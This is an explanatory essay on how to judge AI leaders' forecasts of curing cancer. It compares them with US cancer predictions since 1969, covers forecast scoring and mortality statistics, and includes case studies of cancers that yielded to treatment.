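# Judging which scientific problems AI will solve: lessons from forecasts about curing cancer

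## What a forecast of a cancer cure claims

For more than fifty years, politicians, charities and eminent scientists have named dates by which medicine would defeat cancer, and those dates have passed without a cure. The heads of AI companies now name new dates, which many doctors and drug developers call impossible. This disagreement raises the general question of which scientific problems are tractable, meaning that they would be solved much sooner if people applied far more machine intelligence to them. Domain experts, such as oncologists or number theorists, who work on the scientific problem itself, often answer differently from AI experts, who build or study AI systems for any purpose.

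In cancer, cells multiply when they should not, invade the tissue around them and often spread to distant organs. Transformer, a publication about AI, pointed out in August 2026 that cancer is more than 200 diseases. They start in different cells and affect different parts of the body. Common cancers do not have a single molecular cause, unlike some inherited illnesses such as sickle cell anaemia. Even within one tumour the cells carry different mutations, so a drug that kills most of them may leave resistant cells behind. Cancer kills more than 188,000 people a week.

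A new cancer drug begins as a molecule, an antibody or a living cell that does something useful to tumour cells in a dish. Researchers then test it in animals, mostly mice, to see whether it works and whether it is toxic. After this preclinical work, they run trials in people in three phases. In phase 1, they give the drug to a few dozen people, usually patients for whom other treatments have failed, to find a dose they can tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a hundred patients with one kind of cancer and look for signs of an effect, such as shrinking tumours. In phase 3, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or the best existing treatment and compare the outcomes.

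A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures. Patients care most about how long they live, but that takes years to observe, so many trials use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker substitute such as the time until the tumour starts growing again. A regulator then reviews the results. Shrivastav estimates in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that the whole process takes 10 to 12 years.

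### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

On 23 September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a blog post called "Abundant Intelligence". In its best-known line, reported by The Independent, he wrote that if AI stays on its present trajectory, then "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute" it can work out how to cure cancer. Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. In the longer passage, which appears in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025), Altman gave a tutor for every student on earth as another use for the same power, and concluded that the world should build enough capacity not to have to choose. The remark was therefore mainly a case for more data centres. As a forecast it is conditional, hedged with "maybe", and has no date. Transformer estimates that AI data centres worldwide already draw on about 30 gigawatts, but many firms share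 that capacity and use it for other things, so the lack of a cure does not refute Altman.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has gone further. Shrivastav reports him speaking of an "end of disease" within the next decade, with cures for all illnesses. Hassabis has also suggested that AI could cut the time it takes to develop a drug from ten years to months or even weeks, according to Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*. In the same talk he granted that predicting the shapes of proteins, as DeepMind's AlphaFold system does, is only one part of making a medicine. Researchers still have to show that a compound works and does no serious harm.

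Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the statement that set off the current dispute. Three months earlier, on 15 August 2026, he had taken a quite different tone, writing on X that the talk of AI curing cancer was by now "more a cliché than it is inspiring", that most people thought it deceptive, and that actually curing cancer would work instead. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, noted that Anthropic was then weeks from an expected stock market listing. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) discussed the same post alongside the company's attempts to attract investors.

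Then, on 10 November, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for those investors, in which Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The company's written documents were more cautious. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes the founders' letter, which has AI "potentially curing" cancer and other diseases, and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) reports that the prospectus also uses the word "potentially". Amodei's essay of October 2024 had been more careful too. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), its timeline began only when powerful AI arrived, and it set a different goal for each disease. The sentence in the video has neither qualification, although Amodei went on to promise an "age of miracles" only "if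 we do this right".

The replies came within a day or two. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, said AI might bring real benefits against these diseases but called the ten-year timeline impossible. In the rest of his post, reported in Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI或在十年内攻克癌症、心脏病、精神疾病* (2026), he wondered whether people like Amodei know nothing about medicine or mislead the public on purpose. Melinda Chu, a physician who researches medical AI, attributed the forecast to the share sale. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reported that Rami Elghandour, a biotech executive, said the forecast reeked "of desperation".

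*Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects many more. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the AI industry and chose replies that agreed with him, so the collection doesn't show what share of doctors think this way. But some of the people in it are hard to dismiss as hostile to AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* describes as a self-declared Hassabis superfan, wrote that curing "all these diseases" in ten years is impossible. Rod Wong, a physician who calls himself an AI bull, expects much shorter timelines but objected that drug development has mandatory steps. David Ricks, who heads the drug maker Eli Lilly, thought the forecast "not likely" and expected progress to be "steady and incremental". He had already told a podcast at the start of the year that AI was far from curing cancer (Fortune, 2026).

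Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the claim that AI could cure 90% of human diseases in seven years "complete BS". According to Ramesh, he reported that Vertex tried out about 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 drug compounds and that none of them independently came up with a working drug. This is fair evidence about the tools those firms had at the time, but much weaker evidence about the systems of 2030, which the forecasts are about.

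Amodei had a financial interest because he was selling shares, as do Ricks and Leiden, who run companies whose business AI firms propose to transform. Few of the best-known critics are cancer experts in the strict sense. Lauterbach is a politician, Topol is a cardiologist and Ricks runs a company. Marcus does quote Stephen Davis, a cancer biologist from the drug industry, who was as dismissive as Leiden. He also quotes Nicolas Kirchuk, the head of a cancer drug company, whose reply is more interesting because he made his own forecast.

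### What "cure" may mean

Kirchuk doubted a cure within the decade, since a drug that enters trials today reaches patients in the 2030s. He did think it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as they now live with HIV. Whether that counts as a cure depends on the definition.

Suppose that in November 2036 a new treatment cures nine in ten patients with one rare leukaemia that used to kill most of them. Other drugs keep many people with advanced breast or prostate cancer alive for ten years or more. The cancer mortality rate (annual cancer deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age) has fallen by 35%. Whether the 2026 forecasts of a cancer cure were right would depend on how they defined a cure.

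| What "AI will cure cancer by 2036" might mean | Verdict on these facts |
|---|---|
| A new drug cures one kind of cancer | True |
| Advanced cancer becomes a chronic disease | True for some cancers, false for others |
| The cancer mortality rate halves | False |
| Hardly anyone dies of cancer | False |

The claim in the top row is weak. Doctors already cure most patients with several kinds of cancer, so a forecast of one more drug that does this would not be surprising. The phrase "relics of the past" belongs at the other end of the table, and may be a stronger claim than any listed there. Smallpox is a relic because nobody catches it any more, and by that standard people would have to stop getting cancer, or at least stop noticing that they had it.

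A halved mortality rate falls in between. It would be an enormous achievement, yet Amodei's critics could consistently expect it and still call his forecast impossible. Their disagreement is therefore partly about words, but only partly, because Ricks's "steady and incremental" does not sound like a halving in ten years either.

Cancer mostly affects older people, so in a country with an ageing population, the number of cancer deaths can rise every year while the age-adjusted death rate falls. Each 70-year-old is less likely to die of cancer, but there are many more 70-year-olds. A forecast of a lower age-adjusted death rate can therefore be right even when a forecast of fewer deaths, for the same country and year, is wrong.

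Hospitals and charities often quote five-year survival, the share of patients who are alive five years after diagnosis, but it is easy to misread. A man whose tumour will kill him at 70 might go to the doctor with symptoms at 67. He dies three years after his diagnosis, so he does not count as a five-year survivor. If a scan finds the same tumour at 63 and the treatment does nothing for him, he still dies at 70, but he now counts as a survivor because he lived for seven years after diagnosis. If scans did this for a thousand such men, five-year survival would rise from zero to 100% and the mortality rate would not change. Statisticians call this effect of earlier diagnosis lead-time bias.

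Screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm. Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 people a year with some cancer, and 400 are alive five years later, a survival rate of 40%. A new test then finds harmless growths in another 1,000 people, all of whom are alive after five years. The survival rate rises to 70% (1,400 of 2,000), although the same 600 people have died. Incidence, the number of new diagnoses per 100,000 people a year, has doubled, so by that measure the cancer problem looks worse.

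Early diagnosis still helps when it lets surgeons remove a tumour before it spreads, because people then live longer and the mortality rate falls. But a rise in survival rates alone doesn't show that this has happened, so a forecast stated in terms of survival could come true without anyone living longer.

### How much of a cure would be AI's doing

A forecast that AI will halve the mortality rate also includes a claim about the cause. The loosest such claim is that AI helped, which requires only that somebody used AI along the way. That is already true of most large biomedical projects. When a Moderna cancer vaccine made headlines in August 2026, people in the technology industry hailed it as proof that AI now discovers cancer vaccines. Moderna's scientists had used machine learning, but Transformer points out that the phase 1 trial started in September 2022, months before ChatGPT launched,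 and years of preclinical work came before it.

Saying that AI made a cure come faster means comparing the date it arrived with the date it would have arrived without AI, which nobody can observe. Tractability concerns this claim. A faster step is also easy to confuse with a faster cure. Anthropic's founders write that their models cut the time to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". If the report used to take three months of an eleven-year development process, patients get the drug about 2% sooner.

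The strongest claim is that AI solved the problem, meaning that AI made the decisive step and people would not have managed it for a long time. AlphaFold is the nearest example in biology. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body, when researchers had needed about fifty years to work out half of them by hand. But AlphaFold had learned from structures that biologists had measured. Drug development had nothing comparable by August 2026, when Transformer could find no drug on the market whose makers described it as AI-discovered. Ramesh writes that Anthropic's drug programmes were mostly still preclinical in October.

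People who build medicines with AI tend to distinguish between AI curing cancer and AI helping people cure it. Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotech company Dyno Therapeutics, asked himself whether AI will cure cancer and answered "No", but he answered "Absolutely yes" to whether it will be a critical part of how people do it. Speakers at HLTH, a health industry conference in November 2026, discussed AI for early detection, drug discovery and personalised care. Longworth (2026) answered the title question of *Will AI cure cancer?* with "probably not".

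### How to score a forecast

To be checked later, a forecast needs an event, a date and a probability. TechSpot reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in early November 2026 that AI would make significant strides in biology and health over the next 12 to 18 months. His forecast has a date, but "significant strides" is so vague that someone could probably point to one in any 18-month period.

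A sensible starting point for the probability is the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. The answer can depend entirely on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster counts as similar. If the reference class is dates by which someone said cancer would be beaten, the base rate is close to zero. If it is long-standing problems in biology on which a leading AI laboratory concentrated its efforts, AlphaFold counts as a success and the base rate is higher, but there are too few cases to estimate it reliably.

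Once the outcomes are known, the usual measure of forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster can get 0.25 without taking a view. One miss proves little, because a forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time averages 0.16 on them, misses included.

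The Brier score rewards two different skills. Calibration means that events happen about as often as forecast, so about eight in ten events given 80% happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose that 10 of 100 experimental drugs will succeed. Anna gives every drug 10%. She is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose between drugs. Ben gives the ten winners 40% and the ninety losers 20%. He is poorly calibrated, since every drug he put at 40% succeeded and none he put at 20% did, but he can tell the drugs apart and scores better than Anna, at 0.072. Carl says that every drug will fail and scores 0.10, only slightly worse than Anna, without knowing anything about the drugs.

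Carl's example matters for the dispute over cancer because a person who always says no builds up a good record when success is rare. That record alone does not show whether the person knows anything.

The statements from November 2026 can be scored by reading Amodei's "I think" as roughly 80% and Lauterbach's "impossible" as zero, if 2036 turns out as in the table. If the event is that hardly anyone dies of cancer, Amodei scores 0.64 and Lauterbach a perfect 0. If it is a new drug that cures one cancer, Amodei scores 0.04 and Lauterbach 1, the worst possible score. Neither of them meant the second event, but a company that wanted to declare victory in 2036 could choose it. A forecast that could settle the matter would have to rule out that choice in advance, for example by giving a probability that the US cancer mortality rate for 2036 will be less than half the rate for 2026.

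## Cancer predictions since 1969 and how they turned out

Most of the famous dates for the defeat of cancer come from the United States, whose death statistics make them easy to check. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency that funds much of the country's cancer research, and the American Cancer Society, a large charity, set several of them. The table gives the best-known statements, along with a 1975 progress report by NCI's director, who named no date although a famous deadline was only a year away.

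| Speaker | Date | Claim | Deadline | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer | 1969 | Americans can conquer cancer | 1976 | Drugs cured four cancers; the moon landing had shown what money and planning could do | Missed; the mortality rate was still rising |
| Frank Rauscher, NCI director | 1975 | The outlook is "brighter than it was" | None | Early results from trials and screening | Too vague to check |
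| NCI | 1984 | The mortality rate halves from its 1980 level | 2000 | Fuller use of known prevention, screening and treatment | Missed; down about 4% |
| American Cancer Society | 1996 | The mortality rate halves from its 1990 level | 2015 | Mortality seemed to have peaked, and a broad national effort could push it down | Half achieved; down 26% |
| James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA (he disputed the quotation) | 1998 | Judah Folkman will cure cancer | 2000 | Two drugs had eradicated tumours in mice | Missed |
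| Andrew von Eschenbach, NCI director | 2003 | Nobody suffers or dies from cancer | 2015 | Knowledge was growing exponentially | Missed; about 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015 |
| President Biden's Cancer Moonshot | 2022 | The mortality rate at least halves | 2047 | Better drugs and tests, and lessons from the pandemic | Open |

### The 1976 deadline

In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, a campaign group, ran a newspaper advertisement with the headline "Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer". They told the president that cancer had killed more than 318,000 Americans the year before, and that the country spent 21 times as much on space research as on cancer research. Their scientific case was thin, and they were fairly open about it, saying that drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer and cause temporary remissions in 17 others. Readers could cut out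 a coupon at the bottom and post it to the White House to ask for more money in the 1971 budget.

The best-known quote in the advertisement is from Sidney Farber, the Boston pathologist who pioneered drug treatment for childhood leukaemia: "We are so close to a cure for cancer." He thought the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon. Farber gave no date, but the committee asked why Americans did not try to conquer cancer by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. It wrote that cancer could then be as rare as smallpox or polio, which is close to what Amodei's "relics of the past" would mean.

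The same date appears in the full title of *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, a paper now in the National Library of Medicine, which makes victory by 1976 a national goal. Congress then took up the idea. According to *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003), a report in the cancer policy newsletter The Cancer Letter, resolutions of 1970 called for a cure by the Bicentennial. At least one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1087* (1970), had a looser deadline in its title, which called for a commitment to cure and control cancer "Within This Decade".

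Richard Nixon apparently did not adopt the campaigners' 1976 date, although people often credit it to him. In his State of the Union address of January 1971, quoted in the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*, he asked for an extra $100 million to look for a cure. He borrowed the campaigners' comparison with the moon landing and also compared the task to splitting the atom, but he set no deadline. Later that year, in his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, he asked Americans to put on "the armor of patience" for a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". When he signed the National Cancer Act that December, he described a national commitment "to attempt to find" a cure, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK leaders attended President Nixon's signing ceremony for the National Cancer Act*. The following year,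 in his *Remarks to a National Cancer Conference in Los Angeles, California* (1972), he called biomedical research and treatment "a notoriously uncertain enterprise".

NCI's director, Frank Rauscher, was cautious too. Cancer History Project's *A document in perspective* reprints his January 1975 report, with comments by the oncologist Otis Brawley. Rauscher claimed progress on nearly everything, but his evidence was early signs rather than fewer deaths. In one trial, breast cancer returned in 1 of 30 premenopausal women who took a new drug and in 11 of 37 who took a placebo. In a national screening programme, about 75% of the breast cancers had not reached the lymph nodes, compared with 45% normally.

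Brawley points out that a reference pathologist later reviewed 506 of the smallest growths the screening programme had found and concluded that 66 were not cancer. Nearly all the women with those 66 growths had already been treated, usually with a radical mastectomy.

### Halving the mortality rate

After 1976 NCI replaced the goal of a cure with a numerical one. In January 1984 The Cancer Letter's *NCI Committed To 50 Percent Mortality Reduction By 2000* announced the new goal. Two years later, in *The Next Fifteen Years*, the institute's director, Vincent DeVita, explained where he expected the reduction to come from. He expected halving the number of smokers by 1990 to cut the mortality rate by 15%, and fuller screening for breast and cervical cancer to cut it by 3%. Giving every patient the best existing treatment would cut it by another 10 to 15%, and treatments expected soon would cut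 it by 10% more. These add up to 38 to 43%, so changes in diet would have had to supply the rest. This was a far better forecast than the one for 1976, because people could later check each part separately.

In May 1986, Bailar and Smith published *Progress Against Cancer?*, the best-known attack on the programme. They argued that the mortality rate for all cancers combined was the best single measure of progress, because changes in diagnosis distort incidence and survival, and a single overall rate prevents people from reporting only the cancers with good results. Cancer deaths had risen by 56% between 1962 and 1982. Most of the increase came from a larger and older population, but the mortality rate had also risen, by 8.7%. Bailar and Smith called 35 years of work focused mainly on treatment "a qualified failure" and wanted to move money into prevention. They thought NCI would miss its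 goal for 2000, because the mortality rate would have to start falling very soon and then fall at unprecedented speed.

Oncologists replied that people who died in 1982 had often received the treatments of the early 1970s, so the statistics did not yet reflect the newer drugs. DeVita agreed, and predicted that the gains would appear "early in the 1990s". Some of Bailar and Smith's colleagues wanted to exclude lung cancer, since smoking dominated the trend. Bailar and Smith had already tried this, and it turned an 8% rise in mortality since 1950 into a 13% fall. But when they also excluded stomach and cervical cancer, which had declined for reasons largely unrelated to treatment, the change was less than 1%.

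The mortality rate peaked in 1991, so DeVita had the timing right, but NCI missed its goal by a wide margin. According to the National Center for Health Statistics, the rate in 2000 was only about 4% below the 1980 rate. NCI had stopped mentioning the goal well before 2000.

Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, extended the analysis to 1994, when the cancer death rate was 1% below its peak but 6% higher than in 1970. They saw little reason to change the 1986 verdict. They acknowledged that death rates for the main childhood cancers had halved since the 1970s, entirely because of better treatment, but children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993.

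The 1997 paper "Cancer Undefeated" was more accurate than its reputation for pessimism suggests. It predicted that the decline in cancer mortality would continue and grow, mainly because fewer people smoked and doctors found some cancers earlier, and it did. Its doubts about drugs held up less well. It called the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing" and warned against assuming that "marvelous new treatments" were waiting to be discovered. Four years later, imatinib became available, a pill that turned one deadly leukaemia into a condition most patients live with for years.

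Jacob Bitran, a Chicago oncologist and one of the 1986 critics, was too pessimistic. He did not believe that even wholehearted prevention would substantially change deaths from lung cancer. By 2015 the lung cancer mortality rate among American men had fallen 45% from its 1990 level, and tobacco control was a major cause.

The American Cancer Society (2016) assessed its own 1996 goal of halving the cancer mortality rate between 1990 and 2015. The rate fell by 26% (32% among men and 22% among women), although the reviewers had to estimate the 2015 rate from the trend of the previous five years. They attributed the decline mainly to tobacco control, earlier detection and better treatment. Mortality from cancers other than lung, bowel, prostate and breast fell by only 13% among men and 17% among women.

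The cancer death rate has kept falling, and by 2023 it was about a third below its 1991 peak, according to the Society's later annual statistics. That is an average fall of roughly 1.3% a year. In February 2022 President Biden relaunched the Cancer Moonshot, a federal programme, with the aim of cutting the rate by at least half in 25 years. That requires a fall of about 2.7% a year, twice the average pace since 1991. The Society had earlier set the same goal, also over 25 years, and the rate fell by about half as much as it had aimed for.

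### Watson, Folkman and the mice

On Sunday 3 May 1998, Gina Kolata reported on the front page of The New York Times that two drugs had destroyed tumours in mice. Her story, *A Cautious Awe Greets Drugs That Eradicate Tumors in Mice*, was about Judah Folkman, a Boston researcher who had spent decades looking for ways to cut off tumours' blood supply. It included a prediction that Kolata attributed to James Watson: "Judah is going to cure cancer in two years." The next day, shares in EntreMed, the small company that backed Folkman, rose from about $12 to as much as $85, according to Lewis's *The Kolata Story* (1998).

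Watson denied saying it. In a letter to the Times, he recalled telling Kolata at a dinner that the drugs should be in NCI trials by the end of the year, and that researchers would know about a year later whether they worked. The Times stood by its quotation. Watson's version was still optimistic, because NCI's press office told reporters that same week that human trials would most likely not start until 1999.

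Most of the other specialists were much more careful. Time's *The Hope & the Hype* reported that Folkman had played down his results. Drug companies estimated that thorough trials would take at least ten years. Richard Klausner, then NCI's director, said that researchers had "cured mice of cancer for decades" and that it had not worked in people. The science journalist Dan Greenberg went further and predicted that the mouse research would not save one life within five years.

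By November 1998 NCI had failed to reproduce Folkman's findings, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Professor Defends Cancer Findings* (1998). Ten years later Watson told Web of Stories that the trial had been unsuccessful and that he gets "very enthusiastic at times." One of the two drugs, endostatin, went on sale in China for lung cancer, and he thought it added several months of life when taken with chemotherapy.

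The remark is poor evidence of what cancer researchers believed in 1998. It came from a dinner conversation, its supposed speaker disowned it, and the people closest to the work disagreed with it. But it raised a share price sevenfold in a day, and patients all over the country rang their doctors to ask for the drugs.

### Exponential progress in 2003

On 11 February 2003, Andrew von Eschenbach, a cancer surgeon who had run the National Cancer Institute for a year, told its advisory board that he meant "to eliminate the suffering and death" from cancer by 2015, and the board did not discuss the goal. His two predecessors had deliberately set no deadlines.

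Von Eschenbach insisted that his goal was different from eliminating cancer. Doctors would prevent or remove many tumours and control the rest, so that people lived with cancer as they live with diabetes. Nicolas Kirchuk calls much the same outcome realistic for advanced cancer today, but von Eschenbach meant that nobody would die of the disease. The Cancer Letter's *Alliteration And Prayer Were Andrew von Eschenbach's Tools For Making Progress Possible* reprints a 2005 Senate hearing in which Arlen Specter asked whether the survival rate would rise from two patients in three to all of them. "Yes, sir," von Eschenbach replied. Asked what it would cost to bring the date forward to 2010, he said about $600 million more a year.

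He believed this because he thought cancer knowledge was growing exponentially. In *2015* (Miller, 2003), NCI's own interview with him, he compared that knowledge to a penny that doubles every day for a month. The penny becomes 64 cents after a week and about $82 after two weeks, but more than $5 million by day 30. His evidence was the number of published papers on cancer, which had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. That June, he told the board that cancer research was "somewhere around day 20", in an exchange printed in The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003).

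His own numbers do not support this. The penny doubles ten more times from day 20 to day 30, so knowledge would have had to double about every 14 months in the 12 years before 2015. The count of papers had doubled only three and a half times in 32 years, or once every nine years, and at that rate day 30 would arrive around 2093. He also gave no reason to think that twice as many papers meant twice as much progress for patients. The mortality rate was higher in 1994 than in 1970, despite all the papers published in between.

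Von Eschenbach listed artificial intelligence and supercomputing among the technologies that made the goal feasible, and said that researchers had used them to find protein patterns that indicated early ovarian cancer. Biostatisticians reanalysed the data in 2004 and concluded that the patterns probably came from how the laboratory had processed the samples.

Some specialists supported him. Larry Norton, who led breast cancer medicine at Memorial Sloan-Kettering in New York, told the board that the goal was feasible. Childhood leukaemia, Hodgkin's disease, testicular cancer and a rare cancer of pregnancy had gone very quickly from almost certainly fatal to usually curable, mostly because of new drugs. These cases are strong evidence that progress against a cancer can be sudden, but weaker evidence that the goal could be met for all cancers by one date.

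Susan Love, a breast surgeon on the board, asked how anyone would know in 2015 whether NCI had succeeded, and von Eschenbach acknowledged that nobody had yet developed the measures. Robert Cook-Deegan, a historian of science, feared that the goal would invite "regret in 2016". By November 2005 many directors of NCI's cancer centres thought the timeline too ambitious, von Eschenbach reported in the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Center Directors Helping to Chart Path to 2015*. The Cancer Letter published *Scientists, advocates voice objections to von Eschenbach's conflicts, 2015* (2005) the same month. Harold Varmus, who ran the institute from 2010, said the 2015 claim was not based on reality, according to Big Think.

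MedPage Today's *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016) described the 2015 statement as the biggest mistake of von Eschenbach's life. Von Eschenbach himself still thought the idea was right, but said of the launch, "I screwed it up", because people heard "cure" when he had meant "control".

He also described a meeting with David Baltimore and other Nobel laureates who had attacked the goal. By his account, he told them that a person can stop a jumbo jet from landing without understanding how it flies, and Baltimore conceded that he might have a point. The argument is fair, since doctors have often used drugs successfully before anyone knew how they worked, but it gives no reason to expect success by any particular year.

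### Whether the failures count against today's forecasts

Earlier forecasts about curing cancer failed. Whether people should therefore discount new ones depends on what kind of statements the earlier ones were, how people selected them, who made them, and whether AI changes the conditions under which they failed.

Several of these predictions were closer to fundraising targets than to forecasts. The campaigners of 1969 wanted federal funding, and Cook-Deegan thought the promise of 1976 "was not really sincere". In the National Cancer Institute's *Eliminating Suffering and Death from Cancer by 2015* (2003), von Eschenbach wrote that his goal was "not a promise". The American Cancer Society's reviewers think the best goals go beyond what would happen anyway but are not so ambitious that they paralyse people. People who set goals this way expect to miss some, so a missed goal is weak evidence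 of poor judgement.

This excuses the Society, and perhaps NCI in 1984, but not von Eschenbach, who also said "We can do this by 2015". It doesn't excuse Amodei much either, because he was addressing investors, and a speaker who needs money is just as tempted to exaggerate whether he calls his claim a goal or a prediction. If anything, the fundraising makes the old cases more like his.

A list of famous cancer forecasts also makes forecasters look worse than they were, because people remember spectacular failures and rarely quote modest forecasts that came true. DeVita correctly predicted that mortality would improve in the early 1990s, and Bailar and Gornik correctly predicted that the decline would continue. Even von Eschenbach told his board in 2003 to expect only incremental gains and a slow fall in mortality until about 2010, which is what happened.

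Selective memory can't have hidden a correct forecast that cancer would disappear, though. Everyone would know if someone had predicted the year cancer stopped killing people, whereas many failed cures have probably been forgotten. Selective memory is therefore a good objection to discounting forecasts of gradual improvement, but not to discounting forecasts that cancer will disappear.

Few of the optimists spoke for their field. The 1969 committee claimed that top cancer researchers had no doubt about finding "the final answer to cancer", but this was only a claim that a solution exists, with no date. The later dates came mostly from NCI directors and from a molecular biologist who said he had been misquoted, and other experts objected in 1986, 1998 and 2003. These critics were mostly right, though it is easy to be right by rejecting a date for a cure, and Bitran's mistake about smoking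 shows that doubters could also misjudge what would work. Today's optimists are even further from cancer medicine, and the pattern is much the same, with an outsider or an agency head naming a date and specialists objecting. This is only modest evidence against the new forecasts, because specialists who were merely cautious by habit would object too.

How much we can learn from these failures about AI forecasts depends mostly on whether AI is a new cause of progress. Forecasters have cited computers before. Von Eschenbach liked to ask what Einstein could have done with a laptop, and he predicted the end of cancer deaths from the growth of computing power. But the computers of 2003 stored and searched data for scientists, who did the thinking. Today's forecasters expect machines to do much of the thinking, and far more of it than any agency could hire people to do. If a shortage of good scientific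 reasoning held cancer research back between 1969 and 2015, it undermined every forecast in the table, and their failures are little guide to what happens once the shortage ends.

The record gives some reason to doubt that this was the main obstacle. Money, researchers and papers all multiplied after 1971, but mortality responded slowly, and much of the gain came from people giving up smoking. A defender of the AI forecasts can reply that even a large increase in human effort is tiny compared with what machines may add, and the history can't rule that out. But Cook-Deegan's objection to the 2003 goal, that cancer is "a practical and clinical problem, not a purely scientific one", applies here too. A forecaster who relies on more intelligence still has to explain how it would speed up the practical part.

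The mortality figures are better evidence than the broken promises because they don't depend on who made the promises or why. For the US cancer death rate to halve between 2026 and 2036, it would have to fall by about 6.7% a year, five times the average annual fall since 1991. If the rate kept falling at its usual pace until 2031, while new drugs went through trials, it would then have to fall by nearly 12% a year for five years.

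## Which cancers gave way and which did not

The overall death rate hides large differences in progress between cancers. In the 1950s nearly every child with leukaemia died of it, but in rich countries today nearly all survive. The outlook for adults with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, has barely changed. Researchers worked on these diseases in the same decades with much the same tools, so comparing them gives a natural experiment on what makes a problem easier to solve. It is a rough one, because money and talent tend to follow early success.

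| Cancer | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lymphoblastic leukaemia | Drug combinations, refined trial by trial | Under 10% alive after five years | Over 90% in rich countries |
| Advanced testicular cancer | Cisplatin | 5–10% cured | 80–90% long-term survival |
| Chronic myeloid leukaemia | Imatinib | About 20% alive after five years (US, 1970s) | About 70% |
| Cervical cancer | Screening, then a vaccine against the virus that causes it | 5.6 US deaths per 100,000 women in 1975 | About 2.2 |
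| Lung cancer in US men | Less smoking | About 90 deaths per 100,000 at the 1990 peak | Roughly 60% lower |
| Glioblastoma | Chemotherapy added to radiotherapy | Median survival about 12 months | About 15 months |
| Metastatic pancreatic cancer | Chemotherapy, and a new drug in 2026 | About 3% alive after five years | Too early to say |

### Cures and prevention

Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia is a cancer of immature white blood cells. Before 1950, children with acute leukaemia lived for weeks or a few months, according to the review *Acute lymphoblastic leukemia*. Sidney Farber, who later lent his name to the 1969 campaign, noticed that the vitamin folic acid made leukaemia grow faster, so he tried a drug that blocks the vitamin. In 1948 he reported temporary remissions in five patients, according to *Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* (Hayashi, Makimoto and Yuza, 2024).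 In the early 1960s another group gave two drugs together. The remissions lasted longer, but every patient still relapsed and died.

In 1962 Donald Pinkel, the first director of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, began a series of trials called Total Therapy. He gave several drugs at full dose to kill the leukaemia before resistant cells could take over, and continued treatment for two or three years. *St. Jude Total Therapy studies from I to XVII* (Omar, Basiouny and colleagues, 2022) describes what each trial changed. Seven of the 41 children in the first three studies stayed in remission for years. In the third study half the patients relapsed first in the brain and spinal fluid, which the drugs were evidently not reaching. In the fourth, the disease stayed out of the bone marrow for a median of 33 months on full doses and 16 months on half doses.

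The fifth study enrolled 35 children between December 1967 and July 1968. Pinkel's team now irradiated the head at a higher dose and injected one of the drugs into the spinal fluid. Thirty-two children went into remission, and about half of those were eventually cured. The main drugs were essentially the ones Pinkel had started with in 1962, so the improvement came from how doctors used them.

The gains soon reached ordinary hospitals. In *Childhood cancer survival trends in Queensland 1956-80*, five-year survival was 2.2% and 6.6% in the two groups of children diagnosed up to 1972 and 45% in the next group. Lead-time bias cannot explain such a large jump, because untreated children died within months. *Childhood leukaemia*, a later analysis of all types of the disease, estimated that 25% of children diagnosed in 1971–75 were cured, compared with 68% of those diagnosed in 1991–95. In the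 sixteenth St. Jude study, 94% of patients were alive after five years.

Pinkel could learn this quickly because leukaemia is easy to monitor. A doctor can check a sample of blood or marrow for cancer cells, see within about six weeks whether the drugs have worked, and see many of the failures within a year or two.

Doctors got a good drug for testicular cancer almost by luck. In the 1960s the biophysicist Barnett Rosenberg used platinum electrodes to run a current through a dish of bacteria, to see whether electric fields affect cell division. *From Cancer Patient to Provider* explains that the bacteria stopped dividing because a platinum compound had come off the electrodes, not because of the field. That compound, cisplatin, binds to DNA and damages it so badly that dividing cells die. According to *Management of poor-prognosis testicular germ cell tumors*, doctors cured 5–10% of men with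 advanced disease before cisplatin, and long-term survival is now 80–90%.

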